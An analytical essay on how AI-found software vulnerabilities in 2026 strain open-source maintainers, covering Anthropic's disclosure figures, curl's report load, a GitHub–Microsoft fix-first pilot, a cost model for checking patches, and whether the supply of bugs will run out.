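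Old C and C++ code is hard to verify. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026), who spent years building verification tools, describes how macros, templates and embedded machine instructions defeat methods that work on simplified languages. At Amazon Web Services, small and seemingly unrelated edits have caused Dafny to reject code it had previously accepted. Donaldson moved to fuzzing because it worked on millions of lines of code, but he now thinks AI may let proofs scale.

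OSS-Verify is strong evidence for his new view, because compiled code contains no macros or templates. But its models cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor. Operating systems and servers usually do many things at once, and A Strange Attractor notes that even seL4's multicore version remained unverified.

*Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, by the formal methods company Galois, identifies the bottleneck as a lack of shared infrastructure. Galois counts dozens of incompatible mathematical definitions of C, so a proof made with one tool is often useless in another. The company wants one common definition for each major language, along with compilers and translators that come with their own proofs. It argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that proofs could then replace the race to patch each new vulnerability.

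Working on compiled code removes part of this problem, because programs in different languages all compile to the same kind of machine instructions. But OSS-Verify does not yet reuse proofs of components that several programs share. If ten programs include picread, Claude may have to prove the same decoder safe ten times. Galois is right that sharing proofs would reduce this repetition, but the 123 libraries show that proofs can be useful without it.

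A proof also has no effect if nobody uses the verified software. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web traffic, but most developers kept using OpenSSL, partly because miTLS offered different functions and other programs would have needed rewriting. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* warns funders against paying for AI to replace popular open-source programs wholesale with verified versions. Verifying the existing library lets its users keep it, but the maintainers need an updated proof for every release.

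## The work that still falls to people

A maintainer who has reproduced a bug still has to decide whether it is new, whether it is a security problem, how serious it is, which fix suits the project and when to release it. Machines can help with each decision, but in 2026 people made nearly all of them, and reports arrived faster than maintainers could decide what to do with them.

### Five decisions after a bug reproduces

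A machine can search a project's past changes and public bug reports to find out whether the long-caption bug in picread is new, but it can't search reports that other finders are keeping private. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* mentions an OpenSSL vulnerability that the company AISLE had found, and supplied a fix for, well before Anthropic reported it. A later check, VulnCheck's *anthropic glasswing receipts*, counted 18 published Anthropic findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Finders who keep bugs secret for months can't see each other's unpublished reports, so maintainers are often the first to notice that two reports describe the same bug.

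Deciding whether a bug is a security problem takes more judgement. On 5 November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects that sign up. Each came with a reproducer, and many with a suggested patch. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

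Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) described a real fault, but only 11% described a vulnerability. According to Stenberg, AI models now try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, and often no real application would use that combination. The project has also raised its bar for calling a bug a vulnerability. It still can't ignore minor vulnerabilities, because CVE, the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities, has an appeals process that lets someone else get a true vulnerability listed if curl refuses.

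Severity depends on how likely an attack is to work. In September an Anthropic researcher reported that a malicious server could interrupt an upload in a way that made curl use memory it had already released. In the worst case, the server could run its own code on the user's machine. But the victim would have to upload a file of roughly 135 kilobytes to that server. The attacker would also have to know the victim's processor type and predict the memory layout, which differs between Linux distributions. The maintainers therefore rated the bug high rather than critical, although the report included a complete working reproduction.

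Several fixes can remove the same bug. Stenberg describes a curl bug in which a stray dot after a numerical host, as in `192.168.0.1.`, made curl mistake the number for a name and apply looser rules when checking the server's certificate. He could have made curl reject such addresses, but he chose to make it ignore the dot, as browsers seem to do. At least one user who expected an error has since complained. For picread, the maintainer could refuse long captions or set aside more memory for them. Both fixes would pass every check for overflows, so the choice depends on what the library's users need.

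Release timing involves a similar trade-off. Waiting leaves users exposed, but a rushed release may contain new mistakes, and publishing a fix also shows attackers where the bug was. The curl team confirmed the upload bug within hours of receiving the report on 15 September. It cut the release cycle from eight weeks to six and shipped the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report.

### Anthropic's disclosure dashboard

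Anthropic publishes the largest public record of the backlog in these decisions. Its models produce candidates, which are distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities, counted before anyone checks them. Six outside security firms reproduce candidates, rate their severity and write reports for maintainers. Anthropic also sends maintainers some findings without this review, including when they ask for them. By 2 November 2026 the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed.

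The dashboard's figures for 22 May are still available in Anthropic's announcements and in a copy on a security mailing list, so the change over the following 164 days can be calculated.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | +91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
| Of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 | +13 |
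| Patched | 97 | 629 | +3 |
| Reported and not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18 |
| Patched share of reports | 6% | 12% | – |

The share of reported bugs that were patched doubled while the number of unpatched reports tripled. Maintainers patched about 15 bugs for every 100 that Anthropic reported in this period, which raised the overall share from the 6% patched by May. If reporting and patching continue at the same rates, the share will level off at about 15% and the backlog will keep growing by 18 bugs a day. If Anthropic stopped reporting bugs, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog at their recent pace.

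Anthropic's own backlog is larger. About 28,000 candidates had received neither an outside review nor a direct report. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings but reported only 1,862. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because of limited capacity, and it calls human triage and review the rate-limiting step. It also adjusts the pace of its reports to maintainers' workloads. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were short of time, and some asked for fewer reports. The 21 reports a day therefore understate how many bugs the models find.

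Garrity made a rough estimate from the May figures. Anthropic had taken about 60 days to report 1,596 findings, and at that pace it would need 2.4 years to get through all 23,019 candidates. The same calculation with the November figures and the pace since May gives nearly five years. Garrity acknowledges that many candidates will not survive triage, but someone still has to look at them.

### How far to trust these figures

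Anthropic stopped counting duplicate findings between the two dates. The May total probably includes duplicates, so the number of distinct bugs reported per day was probably higher than 21.

Anthropic expects its count to miss some patches, because it has to scan the code with Claude to find fixes that maintainers made without publishing an advisory. Even if it had missed half of all patches at both dates, the backlog would still have grown by about 15 a day.

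Many reports are also recent, and an unpatched report from October was still within the 90 days conventionally allowed for a fix on 2 November. But the 1,596 reports from before 22 May were all more than five months old by then. Even if all 629 patches had fixed bugs from that group, they would cover only 39% of it. The true share could be higher if Anthropic has since withdrawn many of the early reports or missed many patches, but it could also be much lower, since some of the patches must have gone to newer reports.

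Nearly two-thirds of the reports had no outside review. If those reports were as accurate as the reviewed findings, about 190 of the 3,225 were false. Nobody has measured their accuracy, and the firms mainly reviewed findings that looked severe, so the share of false reports could be higher or lower.

In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) raised a broader doubt in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He thought it strange that Anthropic had found so many bugs and that almost none had patches. He suspected "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic released no details and expected people to trust it.

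The other records from 2026 make the low patch count less strange, since overloaded maintainers are enough to explain it. His objection about secrecy has also lost some force. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic now publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the finding's details. Changing the details later would produce a different hash, so outsiders will be able to check each bug against its hash once Anthropic reveals it. By November the ledger held 7,349 of these hashes. Outsiders can't use it to check the 37,966 candidates, and most of the reported findings were still secret.

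### curl from February to November

The curl project used to run a bug bounty, which paid people who reported vulnerabilities. During 2025, AI-written reports of bugs that did not exist became so frequent, and such a load on the people who received them, that the project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

False reports then almost disappeared, but the work remained. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% to 16% of reports were turning out to be vulnerabilities, a rate as high as or higher than before AI-written reports began. The number of reports had doubled from its 2025 level, which was already more than double that of earlier years.

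The end of payments may have discouraged careless reporters, but it can't explain the whole change. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Django and Wireshark, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Better AI models are the more likely cause, because they would affect every project at once.

The reports also came in bursts. In his weekly email of 18 May (2026), Stenberg mentions 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as curl had received in two months two years earlier. By then the project was getting more than one report a day on average. Earlier in the year, about 43% of reports described ordinary bugs and 15% to 16% described vulnerabilities. The remaining four in ten or so led to no fix in the code, though Stenberg notes in his weekly email of 11 April (2026) that some of the recent ones exposed unclear documentation. If each report took half a working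 day to assess, 30 reports a month would take up three-quarters of one person's working time before anyone fixed anything.

In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) says that for each confirmed report he verifies the claim, assesses its importance, writes a patch, works out which version introduced the bug, writes an advisory, and discusses all of this with the reporter and his team. He typically works 50 hours a week, and the reports were taking up almost all his days. The workload was this heavy even though every vulnerability found in curl in the previous few years had been of low or medium severity. Mythos Preview's first scan of curl had found one low-severity problem.

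*curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the curl project's decision to accept no vulnerability reports in July. Only customers with paid support contracts could still get help. The maintainers rested and reviewed contributions that had been waiting. Stenberg knew of only one report sent anyway, and of no emergency. He acknowledges that it is too early to know whether attackers gained anything. The pause did not slow bug finders. Other projects whose security teams he belongs to received about as many reports as before, and he expected some of curl's to arrive in August instead.

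Curl's 2 September release came with ten new CVE records. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including the serious upload bug. From 26 October the project required reporters to submit low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub. Attackers can now see these bugs before a fix is out, but so can volunteers willing to help. Stenberg accepts that each report still takes as much work, but hopes more people will share it. Public review may also catch incomplete fixes earlier. Whenever curl announces a vulnerability, people now use AI to search for similar mistakes near the fix.

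Stenberg's remark that fixes are usually quick is compatible with Anthropic's figure of two weeks on average to patch a serious bug. He meant the work of writing a fix once the maintainers have confirmed and understood the bug, whereas the two weeks include any wait before someone starts. The average may also be too low. As of May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity bugs that Anthropic had reported. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slowest cases, which are still unpatched.

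### Smaller batches with a fix attached

GitHub and Microsoft tested a different approach, doing more of the checking before contacting maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects (AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty). People download software related to these projects more than 20 billion times a month.

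The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes a trial in which a Microsoft model scanned open-source code and GitHub's security team removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the project. They spent about two days per project on manual checks.

If one researcher did the work, two days for each of six projects comes to 96 working hours, or about an hour per report. If all seven researchers worked on every project, it comes to nearly seven hours per report. At $100 an hour, checking cost between $100 and $700 per report sent, not counting the work of removing duplicates. One of ImageMagick's maintainers said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 to 60 minutes, so the half hour per finding that Contrast Security assumed in its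 example was close to the minimum.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 bugs, a far higher share than in Anthropic's record. A Microsoft project on the Linux kernel had a similar result. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) reports 38 merged fixes. For eight of the bugs, the researchers demonstrated attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

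| Source of the reports | Bugs reported | Known fixes | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot, to 15 November | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Microsoft's Linux kernel work, to 11 November | 59 | 38 | 64% |

The comparison favours the small projects. The six in the pilot came from a GitHub programme that funds open-source security, so their maintainers probably had more time than most. The kernel has many paid developers, while some of the 680 projects Anthropic reported to may have nobody available. Still, the pilot is evidence that maintainers act on reports that a person has already checked and that come with a fix. Checking reports and writing fixes are two of the slowest steps.

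After a fix is merged, it still has to be released, and only 14 of the 55 fixes in the pilot had reached an official release by mid-November. A Netty maintainer said that the bottleneck was now fixing bugs rather than finding them, and that fixing them depended entirely on the maintainers' limited time.

### What maintainers report

A Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, reported in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), suggests that the load extends beyond security. Respondents estimated that about one in four proposed code changes were low-quality or AI-generated, and close to one in three on projects with more than 50 contributors. Maintainers of these large projects worried more about burnout than about code quality.

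These are respondents' impressions, and the question grouped AI-generated changes with bad ones, although an AI-generated change can be good. The finding that project size doesn't help is more informative. Large projects have more reviewers, but their maintainers reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews.

About a quarter of projects without a written policy on AI-assisted code had no check on it. The others relied on reading the code or on knowing the contributor. About one in five contributors who use AI never mention it.

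The number of published vulnerabilities is rising too. *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, cites 88,601 CVE records for 2026 up to 29 October, 125% more than a year earlier. Volunteers, most of them unpaid, triage the reports behind many of these records. In October GitHub restricted private vulnerability reports, which Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*, interprets as an admission that disclosure does not scale when it involves human maintainers.

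### How accurate AI triage is

Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey already use AI to vet submissions, mostly to summarise a change or look for logic bugs. People who use AI say it reduces review time by more than 40%. But curl's maintainers receive four to five times as many reports as in 2024, so even if they saved 40% of the time on every report, they would still have about 2.7 times as much work.

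To save people more work, AI would have to make some of the decisions without a person redoing them. Its measured accuracy varies greatly from one kind of decision to another.

| What the AI judged | Who checked | Share that held up |
|---|---|---|
| A finding is real | Anthropic's outside firms | 94% of 6,376 |
| A finding is of high or critical severity | Mostly the same firms, in May | 62% of 1,752 |
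| A finding in curl is a bug of any kind | curl's maintainers | 91% of 45 |
| A finding in curl is a vulnerability | curl's maintainers | 11% of 45 |

The first row includes bugs that maintainers decline to fix, for instance because they fall outside the project's threat model (its assumptions about which attackers it has to resist), so the problem is less solved than it looks. The curl rows show how much this can matter. curl is an extreme case, because people have searched it for so long that few serious bugs remain. OSS Scanner is also a separate service, and the firms had not necessarily reviewed its findings. Maintainers of a less scrutinised project would probably confirm more than 11%.

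Microsoft's scanning system, codenamed MDASH, has a better score on a narrower test. It runs more than 100 AI agents that look for bugs, debate whether they are real and try to prove them. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* reports that MDASH found all 21 vulnerabilities planted in an unreleased driver and raised no false alarms. With only 21 bugs tested, the true miss rate on similar bugs could still be as high as about 13%. The small driver also contains fewer harmless oddities that could be mistaken for bugs than Windows does. Microsoft did not publish a false-positive rate for its real products, or how many candidates it sorted through to find the 16 vulnerabilities it patched.

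An inaccurate filter can still be useful if its mistakes do little harm. Suppose an AI sorts curl's 30 monthly reports, discarding 80% of those that are not vulnerabilities and 10% of those that are. The maintainers would read about 10 reports a month instead of 30 and miss one real vulnerability every two months. That could be acceptable if the missed vulnerabilities were all minor, but the AI would also be judging severity, and Anthropic's figures show that it overrates many bugs. Overrating is the safer mistake because it sends people too many reports. Before relying on AI triage, a maintainer would need to know how often it underrates serious bugs, and nobody has published that rate.

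Some tasks on Stenberg's list need no judgement. Once a PoV exists, a script can find the release that introduced a bug by testing the middle release, ruling out half of them, and repeating. For curl's 276 releases this takes at most nine tests, if old versions still build and the bug never disappeared in between. Stenberg asks reporters to do this work themselves, to attach a reproducer and a patch, and to begin with a short explanation written by a person. He says that AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, so a true report can take longer to read than an obviously false one.

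Suggested patches often save less time than they seem to. A few of the patches in the batch of 45 were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. When Stenberg described the batch, 11 of the 41 real problems still needed attention.

### If word of a bug leaks before the fix

All these records depend on maintainers having the time they need. Keeping curl's upload bug secret gave its maintainers 29 days to prepare and test a release. A leak would have shortened that period for everyone.

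Suppose picread's long-caption bug became known before the maintainers had a fix. An attacker could give an AI agent the source code and a one-sentence description of the bug, and ask it for an image that triggers the overflow. Agents already do this for most of the bugs in CyberGym.

The maintainers would have less time to look for cases their patch misses, and each website operator would have to decide whether to install the update immediately or test it first to make sure it doesn't break the site. If the maintainers rushed out the patch that refuses only lengths above 64, a file with a length of −1 would still cause an overflow, and every operator would have to update again.

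## A cost model for the forecast

A maintainer who merges the picread patch without reading it saves 45 minutes of work but may release the −1 bug. To compare the saving with the risk, the maintainer can express both in money:

$$\text{checking cost per claim} = m + (1-a)\,h\,w + e\,L$$

Here $m$ is the machine cost of checking one claim, such as a build and a test run. Machines settle a share $a$ of the claims, and each of the rest takes a person $h$ hours at an hourly wage of $w$. A share $e$ of all claims get wrong verdicts that go uncaught, and each of these causes an average loss of $L$, for instance when an attacker breaks into a website that uses picread.

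### Patches

In the AIxCC audit, a plausible patch cost about $3 in model fees and took about 45 minutes to review. At $100 an hour, reading every patch costs $75 each, or 25 times as much as generating it. If $m$ and $e$ are left aside, checking costs the same as generation when

$$(1-a)\times \$75 = \$3.$$

People would then read 4% of the patches, and machines would settle the rest. Each time generation cost halves, the share that people read has to halve too. The dates below use the earlier best guess that this cost halves every five months.

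| Months after the $3 price | Cost to generate a patch | Patches a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00 | 1 in 25 |
| 5 | $1.50 | 1 in 50 |
| 10 | $0.75 | 1 in 100 |
| 15 | $0.38 | 1 in 200 |
| 20 | $0.19 | 1 in 400 |

The audit used a 2025 model, so the market is probably already a row or two further down the table. At one halving every 16 months, it would take more than five years to reach the last row.

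Machines are far below 96%. The strongest checks in Shen and colleagues' study would have rejected 41 of 100 patches by the best agent, which leaves a reading cost of $44 per patch. Rejecting more bad patches can't raise $a$ much further, because most of the remaining patches are good. To reach 96%, machines would have to accept good patches without anyone reading them.

The machine cost eventually matters too. Building Wireshark costs up to 82 cents, more than the 75 cents in the third row. From then on, checking a Wireshark patch would cost more than generating one, even if nobody read the patch. Hardly anyone would mind, though, because a maintainer can afford 82 cents.

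### When it is safe not to read a patch

Suppose that a reader always catches a wrong patch, and that an unread patch has a chance $q$ of being wrong. Reading costs $hw$, and merging unread costs $qL$ on average, so merging unread is cheaper only if

$$q < \frac{hw}{L}.$$

A maintainer also needs evidence that $q$ is that low. As with fuzzing, if an audit of $n$ patches finds no mistakes, the maintainer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/n$. Each audited patch costs $75 to read.

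| Loss from one wrong patch | Highest acceptable error rate | Patches to audit | Cost of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $375 | 20% | 15 | $1,125 |
| $7,500 | 1% | 300 | $22,500 |
| $100,000 | 0.075% | 4,000 | $300,000 |

About 20% of the plausible patches from the best agents in early 2026 were wrong, so merging them unread made sense only where a mistake cost less than $375. The audits in the last row are too expensive for one project, and a new model might need a new audit. Many projects could share an audit, but it would be weak evidence about a project with unusual code.

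The loss $L$ is the hardest input to estimate. It was $292 million for KelpDAO, while most curl vulnerabilities have probably cost nobody anything. No new customers signed up for paid support during curl's July pause on vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) concludes that commercial users weren't worried, although some may have expected to get the fixes for free in August.

Cheap attacks raise $L$. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment with GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. The model turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An incomplete fix is therefore dangerous in a new way, because it shows attackers where to look and leaves the bug open. Slow review also adds risk if the proposed fix is already public.

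### Bugs that arrive with a PoV

The OpenBSD campaign cost up to $400 per finding. A maintainer pays at most about 82 cents for the build and runs that confirm such a bug exists. If one report in 20 still needs half an hour of a person's time, for example because the crash is intermittent or the harness is faulty, that adds an average of $2.50 per report, for a total of about $3. If generation cost falls fivefold a year, it will reach that level in about three years.

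But the maintainer still has to do the triage, because the PoV removes almost all the work of confirming the bug but little of the rest. If triage takes half a working day, which is consistent with the hours to days that curl's reports need, it costs another $400.

### Patches to code that already has a proof

Suppose picread has a proof that no file can make it crash, and someone patches the caption code. An AI then has to repair the proof. In December 2025, such repairs cost between $13.65 and $52 per task. If the property being proved stays the same, nobody has to read the patch to know that it introduces no memory errors. The same kinds of models write patches and proofs, so the costs of both should fall together.

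The proof has to exist first, and a first proof of picread costs $80,000 to $250,000, as much as reading 1,100 to 3,300 patches. A patch that changes the specification also needs a reader. If an AI writes the new specification and nobody reads it, the error rate could be about 11%, as in the earlier illustration. At $700 per mistake, the average loss would be $77 per patch, slightly more than the cost of reading the patch.

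The next table leaves out errors and the first proof, and assumes that reading a changed specification takes 15 minutes. The last two columns assume that model fees fall fivefold and human time stays the same.

| Claim | Generation now | Checking now | Generation after the fall | Checking after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, read by a person | $3 | $75 | $0.60 | $75 |
| Patch, after strong automatic checks | $3 | $45 | $0.60 | $45 |
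| Bug with a PoV, existence only | $400 | $3 | $80 | $3 |
| Bug with a PoV, including triage | $400 | $403 | $80 | $403 |
| Patch to proved code, same specification | $3 | $14–52 | $0.60 | $3–10 |
| Patch to proved code, changed specification | $3 | $39–77 | $0.60 | $28–35 |

### Which input matters most

Human time makes up about 99% of the cost of ordinary patches and triage, so free computing would save less than a dollar per patch. AI summaries that cut reading time by 40%, as some maintainers report, would save $30, but only once. Over several years, the share $a$ matters most, and the error rate determines how far a maintainer can safely raise it.

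The wage could also rise. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a whole economy in which the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while human time limits any fall in the cost of verifying the result. They expect the gap between the two costs to widen. Verifiers could also become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, which AI is taking over.

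They add that leaving work unverified can be profitable for a company even when it harms society, because the company keeps the savings and other people bear part of the loss. In the formula, the company counts only part of $L$. Picread's maintainers save $75 when they skip a review, but the website operators who use picread pay for the break-in.

Evidence since their February paper supports them on triage and patches. In May, Anthropic wrote that finding bugs used to limit progress on security, but that verifying, disclosing and patching them now does. Many agents trusted an attacker-controlled length in Wireshark, which fits the paper's warning that AI checkers share blind spots with the AI they check. The paper's model fits confirmed crashes and proofs less well, because machines do most of that verification and its cost doesn't depend mainly on human time.

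### Whether the supply of bugs will run out

The formula gives the cost of one claim, so the total also depends on how many more claims arrive. If each of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates needed half a working day of triage and 45 minutes of patch review, the work would take about 90 person-years and cost $18 million. That is a small sum for the software industry, but few people know the code well enough to do the work, and many of them are volunteers. They could finish these candidates if no new bugs appeared.

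Long before language models existed, security researchers argued about whether finding bugs depletes them. In the simplest model of depletion, a program has $N$ bugs and people find each remaining one at a constant monthly rate $b$, so after $t$ months they find $Nbe^{-bt}$ bugs a month. With 100 bugs and a rate of 5% a month, they find about five in the first month and fewer than three a month after a year.

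Rescorla tested this model in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* in the mid-2000s, using Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He found no clear decline in the rate of bug discovery for any of them and could not rule out a constant rate. If the rate never falls, the supply of bugs is effectively unlimited, and an attacker is unlikely to find the same bug as a defender. Publishing a fix might then do more harm than good, because it alerts attackers to a bug they would probably have missed.

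*Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, used better data, tracing each OpenBSD vulnerability through the project's version history to see when it entered the code. Over seven and a half years, reports of vulnerabilities that had been there from the start fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second. Only one of seven statistical models fitted well, and it estimated that people had found 67.6% of these vulnerabilities. Depletion was slow, with the typical one surviving at least 2.6 years. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox, and found that both became more secure.

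An earlier paper by Ozment also gave evidence that different bug hunters find the same vulnerabilities. The many duplicates among AI-found bugs are much clearer evidence of this, and they weaken Rescorla's case against looking for bugs at all.

Ozment and Schechter's estimate implies that about 42 of the old bugs remained in 2005, but it could not account for later searchers being much better at finding bugs. In 2026, Mythos Preview scanned OpenBSD and found a 27-year-old bug that had been in the code for most or all of their study.

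Writing for the security company ESET, Tony Anscombe reports in WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) that a team at Arizona State University found about 300 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel with older GPT models. The team found about 600 after improving the workflows around the models, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities. It found bugs faster than it could write reports with proposed fixes. When one system has few bugs left that it can find, a later system may therefore still find many.

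### Firefox as a test

In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* made the strongest case that the flood of newly found bugs will end. It argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will eventually find them all. Mozilla had not seen a model find any bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla also doubts that future models will discover new kinds of bugs that people can't understand, because people designed Firefox in modules they can reason about. This is a good argument about the kinds of bugs models will find, but it doesn't establish how many bugs there are.

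Mozilla closed 423 Firefox vulnerabilities in April, compared with about two dozen in a typical month before, according to heise online's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April as in the previous two*. A newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, has since found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the browser, according to OpenAI (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Mythos Preview had found 271 in its first evaluation, so the lower count is some evidence that fewer vulnerabilities are left to find, though nobody has published how much effort went into each search.

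The 81 bugs also bear on a bolder forecast. In July, ISRG, the nonprofit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, published Josh Aas's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026). Aas wrote that projects with enough money and motivation might remove as many as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026, and Firefox was his main example. If all 81 bugs were already in the code in April, that month's fixes removed at most 84% of the bugs then present. Mozilla has fixed more since, so Aas may still be right, but as he says, nobody knows the total. He expects nearly all projects without the means and motivation to audit their code with AI to be extremely vulnerable, although he thinks AI will narrow the gap between defenders in the average case.

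Firefox's workload had not returned to normal by November. 何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that security fixes took 27% of the team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. A paid team can make room for that by postponing other work, but most volunteers can't.

### New code and faulty fixes

If each fix leaves or creates a bug with probability $r$, removing $N$ bugs takes an average of $N/(1-r)$ fixes. At the 12% defect rate cited earlier for security patches, 100 bugs need about 114 fixes. Even at 40%, they need about 167. Faulty fixes therefore add work, but the total stays finite as long as $r$ is below 1.

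New code could keep the flood of bugs going indefinitely, but most of the current flood probably comes from old code. Ozment and Schechter found an average of 6.6 reported vulnerabilities per million lines of OpenBSD. Anthropic's count of unpatched bugs has recently grown by 18 a day. At OpenBSD's density, that growth would take 2.7 million new lines a day, or about 4,000 for each of the 680 projects. Even if AI now finds ten times as many bugs in the same amount of code, each project would have to add about 400 lines a day. For comparison, the busy curl project merges about ten changes a day.

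That could change as the old bugs disappear and AI writes more code. In Shi, Zou and colleagues' study, recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. Mozilla's article warns that AI-written code may become too complex for people to understand, making bugs harder to find at least as fast as the tools improve.

Aas and Anscombe both expect developers to scan new code before release. This should cut the human time per bug, because the person who wrote the code can fix it the same day, without a private report, an advisory or an emergency release. OSS-Fuzz settled at finding bugs in about 2.2% of sessions, which suggests how often bugs would still turn up.

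### Ways to avoid checking

A project can reduce the work of checking bugs by deleting code. In September, curl dropped TLS-SRP, a rarely used way to log in with a password over an encrypted connection. It also plans to remove NTLM (an old Microsoft login method), SMB (Windows file sharing), HTTP/2 server push (which lets a server send files before the client asks for them) and its own encryption code.

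AI models look for bugs in odd combinations of options, so removing options helps more than their number suggests. curl's 278 command-line options form 38,503 pairs. Removing ten options, or 3.6%, would remove 2,725 pairs, or 7%. But the September release also added four options for signing HTTP requests.

Deleting code from a project doesn't remove it from old copies. Stenberg describes a large US power company that found a vulnerable curl library on its Windows machines and asked him to upgrade it. He could not, because another application had installed that copy, and only that application's developers could replace it safely.

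Moving to a memory-safe language such as Rust eliminates most memory errors as a class. The compiler then checks those claims, so their cost in the formula falls almost to zero. Aas expects the move to continue even if AI removes many bugs from C and C++, because some projects will be overwhelmed by reports if they fix bugs one at a time. He also expects AI to make converting code easier, especially for projects with thorough tests.

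The conversion to Rust is itself a large patch claim, since the new program must do everything users rely on in the old one. Picread has perhaps 5,000 lines. If an AI rewrites them for 20 cents a line and a person reads 200 lines an hour, the rewrite and review cost $3,500, about as much as reading 47 patches. Firefox has decades of C++ code, and Mozilla says it can't stop everything to rewrite it. Rust also doesn't prevent most logic bugs.

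### How published forecasts have fared

In May, Anthropic projected that Mythos Preview's scans up to then would yield nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. The total number of candidates has since grown by 65%, so the real number is probably higher. Anthropic also expected many more patches soon, because most of its reports were still within the 90-day window. Patches rose, but at most 39% of the May reports had a known fix by November.

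In June, Garrity predicted a test of Anthropic's disclosure policy because ten findings in the company's public ledger had already passed the 90-day limit and 168 more would reach it within 30 days. The November totals don't show whether Anthropic published them on time. Most reported findings were still secret, but more than two-thirds of them had reached maintainers after 22 May.

Anscombe suggested in August that discovery might be approaching a peak, although he said this could be misplaced optimism. Microsoft's monthly patch releases covered 169 vulnerabilities in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. At the end of October, the total number of CVE records was still far above the previous year's, so there is no sign of a general peak yet.

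*AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026), dated 2 November, quotes a prediction on X of about 100,000 more bugs "this year alone", a 26% increase in the all-time total. That was about right if it covered the whole of 2026, since the 88,601 CVE records up to 29 October put the year on course for about 107,000. Another 100,000 in the last two months would have required more than five times the average pace.

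These counts also depend on how companies report bugs. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds itself, where it used to group them under one CVE record (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). Other companies may publish none, because the rules don't require CVE records for bugs that a vendor finds internally. A forecast of CVE records can therefore come true or fail without any change in the number of bugs.

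A Strange Attractor predicted that AI would make proof-based verification 3 to 10 times faster over the next few years. The four- to fivefold speed-up for Sergey's borrow checker is already within that range. The essay also estimated that proof effort grows with the square of a program's size. seL4's proof took 20 person-years for 10,000 lines, so by that estimate a proof of curl's 149,000-line library would take about 4,400 person-years, or 440 with a tenfold speed-up. The estimate is for proofs of everything a program should do, so OSS-Verify's narrower proofs for 123 libraries don't contradict it.

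If the square law holds for AI-written proofs too, the cost per line grows in proportion to the size of the program. The cost is currently $16 to $50 per line for a program of seL4's size, so it would be roughly $240 to $750 per line for curl. The law is based on a few proofs that people wrote by hand, and AI-written proofs may scale differently.
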